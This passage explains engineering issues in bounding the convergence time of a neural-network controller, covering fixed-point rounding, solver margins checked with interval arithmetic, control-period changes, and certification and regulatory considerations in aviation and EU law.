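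With an 8-bit state, the minimum is 0.078, far above the tolerance. Rounding can in fact stop two runs from converging. With zero input, a state of 4/128 becomes about 3.6/128 after multiplication by 0.9, and rounding returns it to 4/128. Another run can stay at −4/128 in the same way, so the two runs remain 0.0625 apart forever, even though the network without rounding is contracting.

Calculating the bound also involves rounding, so a solver may return a matrix P that misses the contraction condition by a tiny amount. Engineers can leave a small margin in γ and then check the result with interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for every number. This check uses only the weights, P and γ, so the safety case does not have to rely on the solver.

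Changing the control period changes the time bound even if the weights stay the same. At 20 milliseconds per step, 66 steps take 1.32 seconds, which no longer fits a budget of 1.0 second. The loop bound also needs recalculating because the plant changes more during a longer step. In the two-number loop, the plant's factor per step falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and its coupling to the controller changes too. The network may also need retraining, since it was trained to control the plant in 10-millisecond steps.

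Engineers can automate much of this by making the software build recompute the bound and reject any version whose bound exceeds the time budget. A record of which bound belongs to which weights could form part of the configuration control that EASA expects. Redesign can also have legal consequences, because under the European Union's 2026 regulation, most high-risk systems already on the market when the new obligations begin will have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly.

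### Evidence from use

Yoshihara and colleagues report only simulations and do not describe using their bound in a deployed or certified controller. One of them works at AISIN SOFTWARE, a company in the car industry, which suggests some industrial interest but does not show that the bound has been used in a vehicle. An applicant who relied on their paper would probably have to convince a safety assessor that the method is sound, including the formula and the software that computes it, before the assessor would accept the resulting number.
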